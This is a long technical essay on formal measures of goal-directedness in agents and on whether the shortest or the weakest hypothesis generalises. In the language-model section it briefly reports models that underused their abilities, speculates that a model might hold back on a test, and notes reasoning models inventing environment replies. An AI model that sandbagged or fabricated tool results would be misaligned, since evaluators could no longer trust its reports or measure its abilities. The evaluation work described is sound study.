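Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two hypotheses that an observer can compare using Bayes' rule. The first is that the system is a device, described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. The second is that it is an agent, described by the function it optimises. Every system can be described both ways, so the observer ends up with a degree of belief that the system is an agent, which depends on their prior.

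The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect many input-output rules, give each a prior weight, and average the probabilities that they assign to the observed actions. The average is the device mixture, $M_d$.
2. Collect many goals and work out the best actions for each. Assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over all goals and all values of ε gives the agent mixture, $M_g$.
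3. Give the two mixtures equal prior odds.
4. Apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

The test of this idea uses a grid in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations, so $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules are possible. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

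In each situation, the device mixture first gives every move a probability of 1/4. If the same move has followed n times out of n, its probability rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4). If the triangle goes round a tiny square in open space for 24 steps, it meets four situations six times each. The mixture gives the six moves in each situation a combined probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of all 24 moves, which is 17.7. Lower scores mean better predictions, and a score lower by 1 multiplies the odds in favour of an explanation by about 2.7.

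For an agent that makes a best move at each of T steps, averaging over ε gives a factor of 1/(T + 1), and the choice among four goals gives another factor of 1/4. Each step with two equally good moves halves the probability. A direct path of 20 steps with ten ties therefore scores about 11.4.

The table gives the scores that Orseau and colleagues reported, with the odds that follow from them.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
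|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 300 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | 100 billion to 1 for device |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
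| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

Most of these verdicts match what a person would say, but they depend heavily on which hypotheses are on the lists. In the run with a change of target, the agent mixture allowed for switches between goals. Without that allowance, the mixture scored 92.1, and the comparison would have favoured a device by a trillion to one for the same path. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the wall-follower's result shows only that it was not heading for a balloon.

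The random moves fit neither list. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The method considers only agents and devices, so it assigned a 92% probability to a device.

### The planner hidden in the language

Orseau and colleagues wrote these small classes by hand. For the general case they only proposed a universal prior, in which every computable rule is a possible device and every computable reward function is a possible goal. They also saw a difficulty with this prior, which is that a general programming language can express an interpreter for agents, a program that takes a goal and outputs the best action for it. If the interpreter has c bits, an agent with a goal of l bits is also a device of l + c bits. The odds in favour of "agent" can then never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the observer watches. An observer can also recast any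 rule as the goal of following it, so the odds in favour of "device" have a similar limit.

The limit on the odds may be high, since a 500-bit interpreter would allow odds of about $10^{150}$ to 1. But the odds would then measure the wrong thing, the length of the interpreter. If the best way to describe a perfect Go player as a device is to give the goal plus the interpreter, the agent description is shorter by the length of the interpreter. The margin would be the same for a perfect chess player. On a reference machine with a built-in instruction for planning, it might be ten bits for both.

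A speed prior penalizes the interpreter for the time it spends searching for good actions. But this creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture gets the results of that search without the penalty. The observer has already solved the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each action from the values of the situations it can lead to. Take a 100-bit device that runs for a million steps. Its running time adds 20 bits, for a total of 120. If a goal that rewards exactly its actions takes 110 bits, the device counts as an agent. The same happens with any sufficiently slow device.

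To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a goal of l bits the weight $2^{-2l}$ instead of $2^{-l}$. The contrived goal then counts as 220 bits, and the device description gets more weight. But the factor of two has no deeper justification, and it penalises agents with complicated goals. If the interpreter takes 200 bits and its search takes $2^{40}$ steps, an agent with a goal of l bits counts as l + 240 bits when described as a device and 2l bits when described as an agent. It is therefore classified as an agent only if its goal has fewer than 240 bits, however well it pursues that goal.

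### Kosoy's measures

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, compares the length of a goal with how hard it is to serve the goal equally well by chance. For a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a number to how well a policy does, let

$$g(\pi\mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\big]$$

where π′ is a policy drawn at random from some distribution ξ. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as π, then g is 10 bits. The degree to which π is an agent with goal U is g(π | U) − K(U). To infer which goal a system has, Kosoy gives each candidate U a weight proportional to 2 to the power of this difference.

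Suppose a system reaches the exit of a maze with 20 junctions, each with a left and a right turn, where only one sequence of turns leads to the exit. If the random policies toss a coin at every junction, one in $2^{20}$ also reaches the exit, so g is 20. If the goal of reaching the exit takes 8 bits to specify, the system scores 20 − 8 = 12.

A system that turns left at every junction might have the goal "always turn left", which takes perhaps 5 bits to describe. Again, only one coin-tossing policy in $2^{20}$ achieves the goal as well, so the system scores 15 and looks more like an agent than the one that found the exit. To avoid this, the random policies must come from an Occam-style prior over programs. A program that always turns left is about as short as the goal, so it has a probability of around $2^{-5}$, and the system's score falls to about zero. If the path to the exit has no pattern,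 random programs still find it only about once in $2^{20}$ tries, so the system that found the exit keeps its 12 bits. The stone also scores about zero, because many short programs do nothing.

The interpreter's length matters again in longer mazes. Suppose the policy sees a map of a maze with 10,000 junctions. A list of turns takes 10,000 bits, but a 500-bit planner and the 8-bit goal take only 508. Random programs therefore succeed with a probability of at least about $2^{-508}$, and no solver can score above 500, the length of the planner.

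An earlier version by Kosoy used the length of the shortest equally good policy instead of the rarity of such policies, and also subtracted the complexity of the agent's beliefs. To the length of the program that builds the policy, this version can add the time and memory needed to build and run it. A planner's search through a huge maze then adds to the total. Kosoy later noticed that the measure makes sense even without counting time and memory. If the agent's beliefs are Solomonoff's prior, the best policy is uncomputable, so no interpreter of finite length can match it and its score is infinite, while any system that a program can describe has a finite score.

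Changing the reference machine shifts these scores by at most a constant, whereas it can reverse a ranking by the Legg–Hutter measure. This bound is an improvement for very large scores, but it does not help much with the maze, where a constant of 20 bits would exceed the score. The unbounded measures are also uncomputable because they contain K.

### Goals and mistakes

A goal predicts behaviour well if the system is good at pursuing it. People often pursue their goals poorly, and their mistakes follow patterns that a random error rate does not capture. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, mistakes included. The pair fits if p(R) is the person's actual policy.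 They assume that the observer knows this policy completely, so further observation cannot help.

Consider a chess player who usually finds good moves but regularly overlooks knights. The natural description is that the player wants to win and has a blind spot. The following descriptions predict exactly the same moves:

- The player wants nothing and makes these moves regardless.
- The player wants to make precisely these moves, and always succeeds.
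- The player wants to avoid precisely these moves, and always fails.

Each of the three descriptions takes only a few instructions to construct from the policy. No correct pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that all three are within a small constant of the shortest possible length. The proof holds for any reference machine on which those few instructions are short.

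They prove a similar result about a description that is harder to dismiss, in which the chess player wants to lose but has a planner that works against whatever the player wants, with the same blind spot for knights. This pair of goal and planner differs from the natural one by two minus signs, so its complexity is almost the same, but an assistant that accepted it would help the player lose.

A penalty for running time does not remove the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three descriptions in the list, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other contrived pairs to take their place.

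They also believe that the natural description is considerably longer than the contrived ones, but they offer arguments for this, not a proof. The natural description has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine what counts as a mistake.

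Critics replied that these arguments show that the natural pair is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy. If a brain produces behaviour by combining something like goals with something like planning, the shortest program may contain both, and the contrived pairs would then be slightly longer. They added that the same argument would count against physics. One can describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws. Defenders answered that a physicist can settle for correct predictions, while someone who wants to help a person has to know which part of the description is the goal.

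The critics are right that the length of the natural pair is an open question, but the result about the two minus signs does not depend on it. The natural pair may be a few bits shorter than the version with the two minus signs, but a different reference machine could reverse so small a difference.

Kosoy's measure rules out all four rival descriptions. Every policy serves the empty goal equally well, so g is zero. The goal of making exactly the observed moves takes about as long to describe as the policy itself, which cancels out the policy's rarity. Almost any random policy does at least as well at avoiding those moves, or at losing at chess, so g is again close to zero. The measure works because it assumes that systems are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption and argue that it cannot be derived from observations. People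 largely agree about one another's goals, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Assuming competence still leads to errors about anyone who sincerely wants something and is systematically bad at getting it.

False beliefs cause the same ambiguity as bad planning. In Levine's example, a drone sets a pizza down on a highway because its map marks the highway as the delivery address. A drone with a correct map and the goal of leaving pizzas on highways would do the same. Levine notes that one cannot infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour without further assumptions. The theorems that extract a world model from an agent's choices avoid this ambiguity because the tester knows the goal.

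### Better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a measure that a computer can evaluate for small problems. They ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For each average level of success that is attainable, they find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This covers competent and incompetent pursuit of the same goal. For a single decision with n options, the score is

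$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbf{E}_\pi\big[\ln \pi'(a\mid s)\big] + \ln n$$

where π′ ranges over these maximally random policies, a is the choice and s is what the system has observed. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, since entropy is the usual measure of randomness.

In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts its behaviour also does so 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

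A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two cases.

The baseline of random behaviour is a more serious limitation than the missing sign. A toy car with a smell sensor and a one-line rule would score as high as the mouse, because the measure does not test whether a mechanical rule predicts the behaviour equally well. The comparison of agents and devices was meant to test this.

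If the observer does not know the goal, the score is the highest that the system gets for any goal in a given class. Unlike Kosoy's measure, this one does not penalise complicated goals. If the class includes a goal that rewards a policy's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The observer therefore has to specify in advance which parts of the world the system's goal might concern. Even then, the measure cannot always distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate events, the system's score for those events is at least as high as its score for the outcome.

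Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also look for a measure that is easier to compute. They compare how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies. For example, one might choose a reward function at random and solve for a near-optimal policy, while the other chooses the policy itself at random. They train a classifier on examples to estimate the ratio of the two likelihoods. In toy environments with ten states, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often.

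They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on either one random word fragment per text or every fragment, as an analogue of rare and frequent rewards. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart from their internal activity, even after fine-tuning on a different set of problems, so the training method leaves a recognisable trace. The result is linked to goals only by the analogy with rewards, which is loose.

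### Language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not have made full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring the ability on its own. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

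In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is off by about 10%. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that the model's towers average 17 cm, and that a model with the same measuring skill could average 18 cm. The score is then 2/3. To find the average a model could reach, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, recorded its errors, and simulated how well it would build with errors of that size.

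Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. One model performed somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter. The models ranked roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable trait.

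This method addresses Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by adding the assumption that a model tries hard on the small task. If the model also holds back there, the score overstates its goal-directedness. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may be pursuing speed efficiently when it stops measuring. The tests date from March and April 2025 and left out the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the environment's replies, so the scores don't show how goal-directed the much stronger models of late 2026 are.

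Measures of this kind need a precise goal to score behaviour against. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural methods falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. Even in the simple grid, if a triangle heads for the magenta balloon, its goal could be that balloon, anything magenta, or that corner of the grid.

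Sometimes only a system's internal reasoning can show which goal it has. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, and she calls when Bob bets as if his were even stronger. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him with a big win and have concluded from his confidence that he will beat her. These opposite goals lead to the same call through different reasoning, so anyone who could read her reasoning would know which goal she had, provided they interpreted its parts correctly.

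Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to examine a model's internals in this way. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on grids with walls. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

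Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid, including its own position, the goal and the walls, from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were right for roughly 70 to 75% of squares. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct if the grid had matched the reconstructed map. They infer that many failures come from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

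The inference is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the case. With only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will often imply the wrong move by chance. Across all moves, 87% were correct on the true grid and 83% on the reconstructed maps, so the true grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly better. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity to shift the apparent position of the model or the goal, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They have therefore not yet shown that the model uses the map they can read.

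## Whether the shortest hypothesis is the one that generalises

Several programs can pass the same test and behave differently afterwards, and the shortest-program rule chooses among them by length alone. Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) that the hypothesis most likely to generalise is the one that rules out the least, however long it is. A short hypothesis can rule out almost everything, as "All things are blue crabs" does, and a long speech may assert nothing.

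### Statements, tasks and models

Bennett starts from states of the world and yes-or-no facts about them. A vocabulary is a finite set of such facts. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together, and its length is the number of facts in it. The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, or all the fuller descriptions compatible with it. A statement's weakness is the size of its extension.

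A task consists of situations and correct decisions. A situation is a partial description, a decision is any way of completing it, and some decisions are correct. A hypothesis h, which is also a statement, is a model of the task if it permits exactly the correct decisions:

$$Z_S \cap Z_h = D$$

Here $Z_S$ contains all completions of the situations, $Z_h$ is the extension of h, and D is the set of correct decisions.

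The learner knows a small task that is part of a larger, unknown one. It picks a model of the small task, and the model generalises if it is also a model of the larger one. Usually several models fit the small task, so the learner needs a rule for choosing, such as taking the shortest or the weakest.

### A shorter hypothesis that fails

Bennett's counterexample to the shortest-hypothesis rule uses letters for facts. It is easier to follow with a worked example about four bits from *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022), whose facts match those letters. Fact j is that the first bit equals the third, fact k is that the second equals the fourth, and fact z is true only of 1111 and 0101. The language contains six complete descriptions: 1111, 0111, 1011, 0101, 1010 and 0000.

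In the known task, the first two bits are 11 or 01, and the correct completions are 1111 and 0101. The hypotheses {z} and {j, k} both permit these two and exclude 0111, so both are models. {z} is shorter because it has one fact instead of two, but it is compatible with only two of the six descriptions. {j, k} is compatible with four, because 1010 and 0000 also repeat their first two bits. If the larger task is to copy the first two bits whatever they are, only {j, k} generalises.

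The example works only because the list leaves out partial descriptions. Bennett's definition counts every set of facts that can be true together, so "the first two bits are 1, and z" should be a decision too. It contains z but not j and k, so {z} permits it and {j, k} does not. With that decision included, the two hypotheses would no longer be models of the same task.

Taken literally, the definition makes the shortest model the weakest, as long as every situation has a correct decision. Let h and g be models of the same task. Adding h to a situation gives a decision that h permits, so the decision is correct and g must permit it too. Every fact in g must therefore be in h or in the situation. This holds for every situation, so two models can differ only in facts that all the situations share. Dropping those facts makes a model both shorter and weaker. On such tasks, the shortest model can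 therefore fail to be the weakest only if we count complete descriptions alone, as Bennett's example and experiment do.

### The experiment

Bennett compared the two rules on binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four bits of output. Each operation has 16 correct eight-bit strings, one for each input. The program deleted the same bit from all 16, and the learner had to restore it. The learner saw between 4 and 14 of the correct strings, found a weakest and a shortest hypothesis that fitted them, and used each to predict the full set. A hypothesis counted as generalising only if it predicted exactly the 16 correct strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

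The table gives the share of trials in which each hypothesis generalised, with 95% error margins.

| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.11 ± 0.039 | 0.10 ± 0.037 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 ± 0.064 | 0.13 ± 0.048 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 ± 0.106 | 0.24 ± 0.097 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 ± 0.026 | 0.01 ± 0.011 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 ± 0.045 | 0.08 ± 0.034 |
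| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 ± 0.061 | 0.21 ± 0.050 |

With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest hypothesis generalised two to three times as often as the shortest. With six examples, the error margins for addition overlap almost completely. Those for multiplication do not quite overlap, but the difference comes from at most about 13 successes against 3, and such error margins are unreliable with numbers this small.

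In his summary, Bennett reports that the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both ends of that range come from the trials with six examples, where the evidence is most limited. In later papers, he describes the result as an improvement of 110 to 500%, which would mean 2.1 to 6 times the rate.

He also reports a score for partial success, the share of the 16 correct strings that a prediction included. For addition with six examples, the weakest hypotheses averaged 75% and the shortest 48%. The score automatically favours weak hypotheses because it has no penalty for including wrong strings. A hypothesis that allowed all 256 possible strings would score 100%.

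The shortest hypothesis in this experiment is the one with the fewest elements in a particular logical language. In the 2022 paper, Bennett explains that he cannot directly compare this measure with Kolmogorov complexity in his framework. Program length requires a machine to interpret the program, and he designed the framework to do without one. The experiment therefore does not test the shortest-program rule on a universal machine, where "add the two numbers" is a short program.

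The set of candidate hypotheses matters too. Bennett says the possible statements were every expression about the eight bits that propositional logic can form. If the learner could have chosen any of them, the weakest hypothesis after ten examples would have excluded only the ten completions known to be wrong and allowed the other 246 strings. It would have permitted both values of the missing bit in each of the six remaining cases, and so never generalised. The weakest hypotheses did often succeed, so the program must have searched a narrower set, and whatever narrowed it explains part of their success.

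### Counting the tasks that a hypothesis fits

Bennett also offers a proof that, if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest model is necessary and sufficient to maximise the chance of generalising. Suppose the larger task could involve N decisions outside the known task, and a hypothesis permits m of them. According to the proof, the hypothesis generalises to $2^m$ of the $2^N$ possible larger tasks, so each further decision it permits would double its chances.

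We can check this on the four-bit example. Suppose the larger task adds the situations in which the first two bits are 10 or 00. The language has three completions for these, 1011, 1010 and 0000. Any subset of the three could be the correct ones, so there are eight possible tasks. {j, k} permits two of the completions and, by the proof's count, generalises to four of the eight tasks. {z} permits none of the completions and generalises to one task.

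But a model must permit exactly the correct decisions. {j, k} is a model only if 1010 and 0000 are correct and 1011 is wrong, and {z} is a model only if all three are wrong. Each of these is one case in eight. In general, once the situations are fixed, each hypothesis fits exactly one set of correct decisions, the set it permits. All models of the known task therefore generalise to the same number of larger tasks. If all tasks are equally likely, as Bennett assumes, neither weakness nor length gives an advantage.

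The proof's count would be right under a looser standard, where a hypothesis succeeds if it permits every correct decision, even if it also permits wrong ones. Bennett's second argument, that a hypothesis must be weak enough to permit all the correct decisions, has the same limitation, because a hypothesis can also be too weak. Under the looser standard, as Bennett accepts in a footnote, the best hypothesis for someone with no information is the empty one, which claims nothing. But that hypothesis is like a chess adviser who permits every legal move, and so never excludes the best one but doesn't help the player choose it.

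Other assumptions about tasks can favour weakness. Suppose each new decision is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A hypothesis that permits m of the N new decisions then fits exactly with probability

$$p^m(1-p)^{N-m}$$

At p = 1/2, where all tasks are equally likely, every hypothesis has the same chance. At p = 0.9, {j, k} has a chance of 8.1% and {z} only 0.1%. At p = 0.1, their chances are 0.9% and 72.9%. Weakness is therefore a good guide when most options are acceptable and a bad one when few are.

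Preferring weaker hypotheses also works better if every situation must have at least one correct decision. This requirement rules out {z}, which permits no decision in the new situations. But in many problems, each question has exactly one right answer. All hypotheses that give one answer to every question are equally weak, so weakness gives no basis for choosing among them.

Weakness has a practical advantage over Kolmogorov complexity because a program can compute it. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many statements, so a program can count those compatible with a hypothesis. But a vocabulary of 100 facts allows up to $2^{100}$ statements, and Bennett acknowledges that the vocabulary has to be small.

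### How the language determines length

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives a different argument against length, that it depends on the language. Suppose the vocabulary contains a fact for every possible set of states. Then any statement, however long, is true in exactly the same states as some single fact, so every hypothesis can be written as a statement of length one. Bennett's four-bit vocabulary from 2022 already contains a fact that means "j and k". Adding it to the counterexample makes the copying rule as short as {z}, so length no longer favours the wrong hypothesis.

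Actual languages have limited vocabularies, so some conditions take more words than others. Bennett argues that short hypotheses generalise better only if the language gives weak constraints short forms. He compares this to the way people who travel by ambulance are more likely to die than other people, because severe injury causes both the ambulance ride and the higher risk of death. Similarly, he thinks weakness makes a hypothesis generalise, and a well-designed language also makes weak hypotheses short. He expects languages to be like this because programmers and natural selection both favour versatile tools.

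The claim that weakness is the real cause relies on the 2023 proof, so the mistake in that proof affects it too. The explanation of why languages favour weak constraints is informal, and Bennett does not test it on any actual language. His point that length depends on the language relies on neither that claim nor that explanation, and it agrees with what Leike and Hutter proved about reference machines.

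However, a count of facts leaves out the length of the words that name them. Four bits have 16 possible states, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sets of states. If each set has its own word and all the words are equally long, each word takes 16 bits. This language corresponds to a uniform prior, with no preference among hypotheses. By Kraft's inequality, no language can give every hypothesis a short word, so a designer can make any chosen hypothesis short only by making others longer.

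Bennett (2025) takes a more conciliatory view in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writing that a learner can seek both weak constraints and simple forms, and that a well-chosen set of representations would make the two coincide.

### No free lunch

The corrected count of tasks is an instance of a more general result. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every way of labelling the cases is equally likely. Three unseen yes-or-no cases, for example, have eight labellings. Whatever a learner guesses, it gets all three cases right under one labelling, two right under three, one right under three and none right under one. On average, half its guesses are right, the same as for coin tosses, and the cases already seen do not help. A related theorem states that for every learner there is a task on which it probably does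 badly and another learner does perfectly.

No-free-lunch theorems rule out any proof that short hypotheses, or weak ones, do best on average when all tasks are equally likely. Anyone arguing for either preference must therefore assume something about which tasks are likely to come up.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that real tasks are nothing like a uniform sample. They show this by compressing the labels in real datasets. Any classifier that beats guessing can shorten the record of the labels, because one can store the classifier and only the information needed to correct its predictions. For example, listing ten million yes-or-no labels takes ten million bits. If a classifier takes one million bits and the corrections take half a bit per label, the total is about six million bits.

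Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in tables of data and in two standard collections of small photographs. The compressed labels took up far less space than random labels could. The team also proved that, on random labels, a classifier much smaller than the dataset almost certainly cannot do appreciably better than guessing. For example, with 100 million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier of a million bits could save only about a hundredth of a bit per label.

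In another experiment, researchers rearranged tables, such as records of airline delays, into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. A bound based on the compressed size of the networks accounted for most of their accuracy on new cases. Since the tables contained nothing like a picture, this suggests that quite different problems share some structure.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who treats all tasks as equally likely, whether to show that learning is impossible or to defend weakness. But people usually collect and publish datasets because they expect to find a pattern in them, so these datasets are not a random sample of problems. The results also do not show that the shortest hypothesis that fits is the best one, which would require short hypotheses to be right more often than longer ones that fit equally well. Past success with compressible data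 supports predictions about new tasks only if those tasks resemble the old ones, which is itself an inductive assumption.

A searcher who cannot decide between length and weakness can test both criteria on fresh data. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing among many learning methods by their results on held-out cases causes little overfitting. By the finite-hypothesis bound they use, someone who picks the best of 1,000 methods on 10,000 independent held-out cases can be 99% confident that that method's true error rate is at most about 2.4 percentage points above the observed one. This works only if the held-out cases come from the same source as the later ones, so it does not help with an agent that will face a new kind of problem.

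### Two versions of Occam's razor

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out that people use "Occam's razor" for two principles. The first is that if two models are equally accurate on new data, we should prefer the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. Domingos considered this essentially correct, since simpler models are easier to understand. The second is that if two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will probably be more accurate on new data. He argued that this has no foundation as a universal principle and fails as a practical rule. He suggested avoiding overfitting by using knowledge about the particular field to restrict the models.

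The shortest-program rule is meant to pick out programs that will do well later, so it needs the second principle. Even the first principle gives it only limited support. A universal search can be written in a few lines of code, but it is hard to predict which program it will find or what that program will do.

Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* adds that the razor is about truth, whereas the bounds in learning theory are about performance. The hypothesis that performs best may be false. With five noisy measurements of a slightly curved relationship, for example, a straight line often predicts better than a fitted curve of the correct form, because noise distorts the curve more. It is then sensible to prefer the line even if the relationship is known to be curved.

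Learning theory supports the more modest principle that a hypothesis's good test record is more trustworthy when the hypothesis comes from a small set of candidates. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) combines arguments from both sides of the debate into a qualified justification of the razor. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* concludes that the theorem about short hypotheses does not justify the razor, and traces this conclusion to a 1978 paper by Judea Pearl on which the theorem was based.

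### Whether Solomonoff's theory justifies the razor

Solomonoff's error bound can look like a proof of Domingos's second principle. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) reconstructs the argument as follows.

1. Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations of the data.
2. These predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

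"Essentially every case" means whenever the data come from an effective source, one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg uses a 2013 theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. Each universal machine gives one of Solomonoff's predictors, and the theorem states that these predictors are exactly the mixtures of all effective sources, with any positive weights that a program can also approximate from below. Defining the predictors as mixtures does not involve program length.

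With the second description, the first step of the argument becomes "these predictors assume that the source is effective", and the next becomes "they are reliable if the source is effective". The conclusion is then only that these predictors work when their assumption is true. As Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all." Mixtures over any other countable class of sources also work when the source is in the class, even if the class has nothing to do with simplicity.

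In 2026 Sterkenburg added that the coin tosses that supply a machine's input need not be fair. Suppose the coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9. A program of ten 1s then has a weight of about 0.35, while the two-bit program 00 has a weight of 0.01, so the longer program counts 35 times as much. Yet the set of predictors obtained from all suitable machines with this coin is the same as Solomonoff's.

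A defender can answer that the theorem is about the whole class, but someone has to use a particular predictor from it. On a given machine, weighting by length is a safe choice because no other computable weighting does much better. This is correct, but it does not justify the choice of machine or show that the sources we actually meet have short programs in that machine's language.

In 2016 Sterkenburg thought effectiveness might be more useful as a limit on the prediction methods people can design than as an assumption about the world. If every possible method is effective, Solomonoff's predictor will eventually do as well as any of them. In 2026 he no longer defends this view, because the predictor's own forecasts cannot be approximated from below and so are not effective in this sense. He now advises researchers to work out which assumptions a learning method makes and what kinds of data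 they suit.

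## Evidence from neural networks and program search

Sterkenburg advises working out what a learning method assumes and what data suit it. This is hard to do for neural networks because nobody writes down a network's assumptions. A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these until the outputs match a set of examples. Large networks often have more parameters than examples, so they could fit the examples in vastly many ways, most of them useless on new cases. Trained networks often generalise all the same, which suggests a bias towards some functions over others, and experiments indicate that the bias is towards simple ones.

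This is not yet evidence for the shortest-program rule. Checking the rule directly requires finding several programs that pass the same test, as in Bennett's experiments, and comparing how the shorter and longer ones do on new cases. For agents, the new cases would have to include new environments.

### Random networks and simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that take seven bits and output yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced. This resembles Solomonoff's coin tosses, with random parameters instead of a random program. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Since K is uncomputable,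 they estimated complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which gives short codes to strings with many repeated parts.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found the same pattern in 2018, with the probability of a function falling roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as the weights assigned by the universal prior do. But they could not change the strength of this bias towards simple functions, so something other than the bias might have explained why networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which drawing the initial parameters from a wider range weakens the bias.

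They trained such networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance. Networks with a strong bias toward simplicity made clearly fewer errors on simple targets than networks with a weak one, but both did badly on very complex targets.

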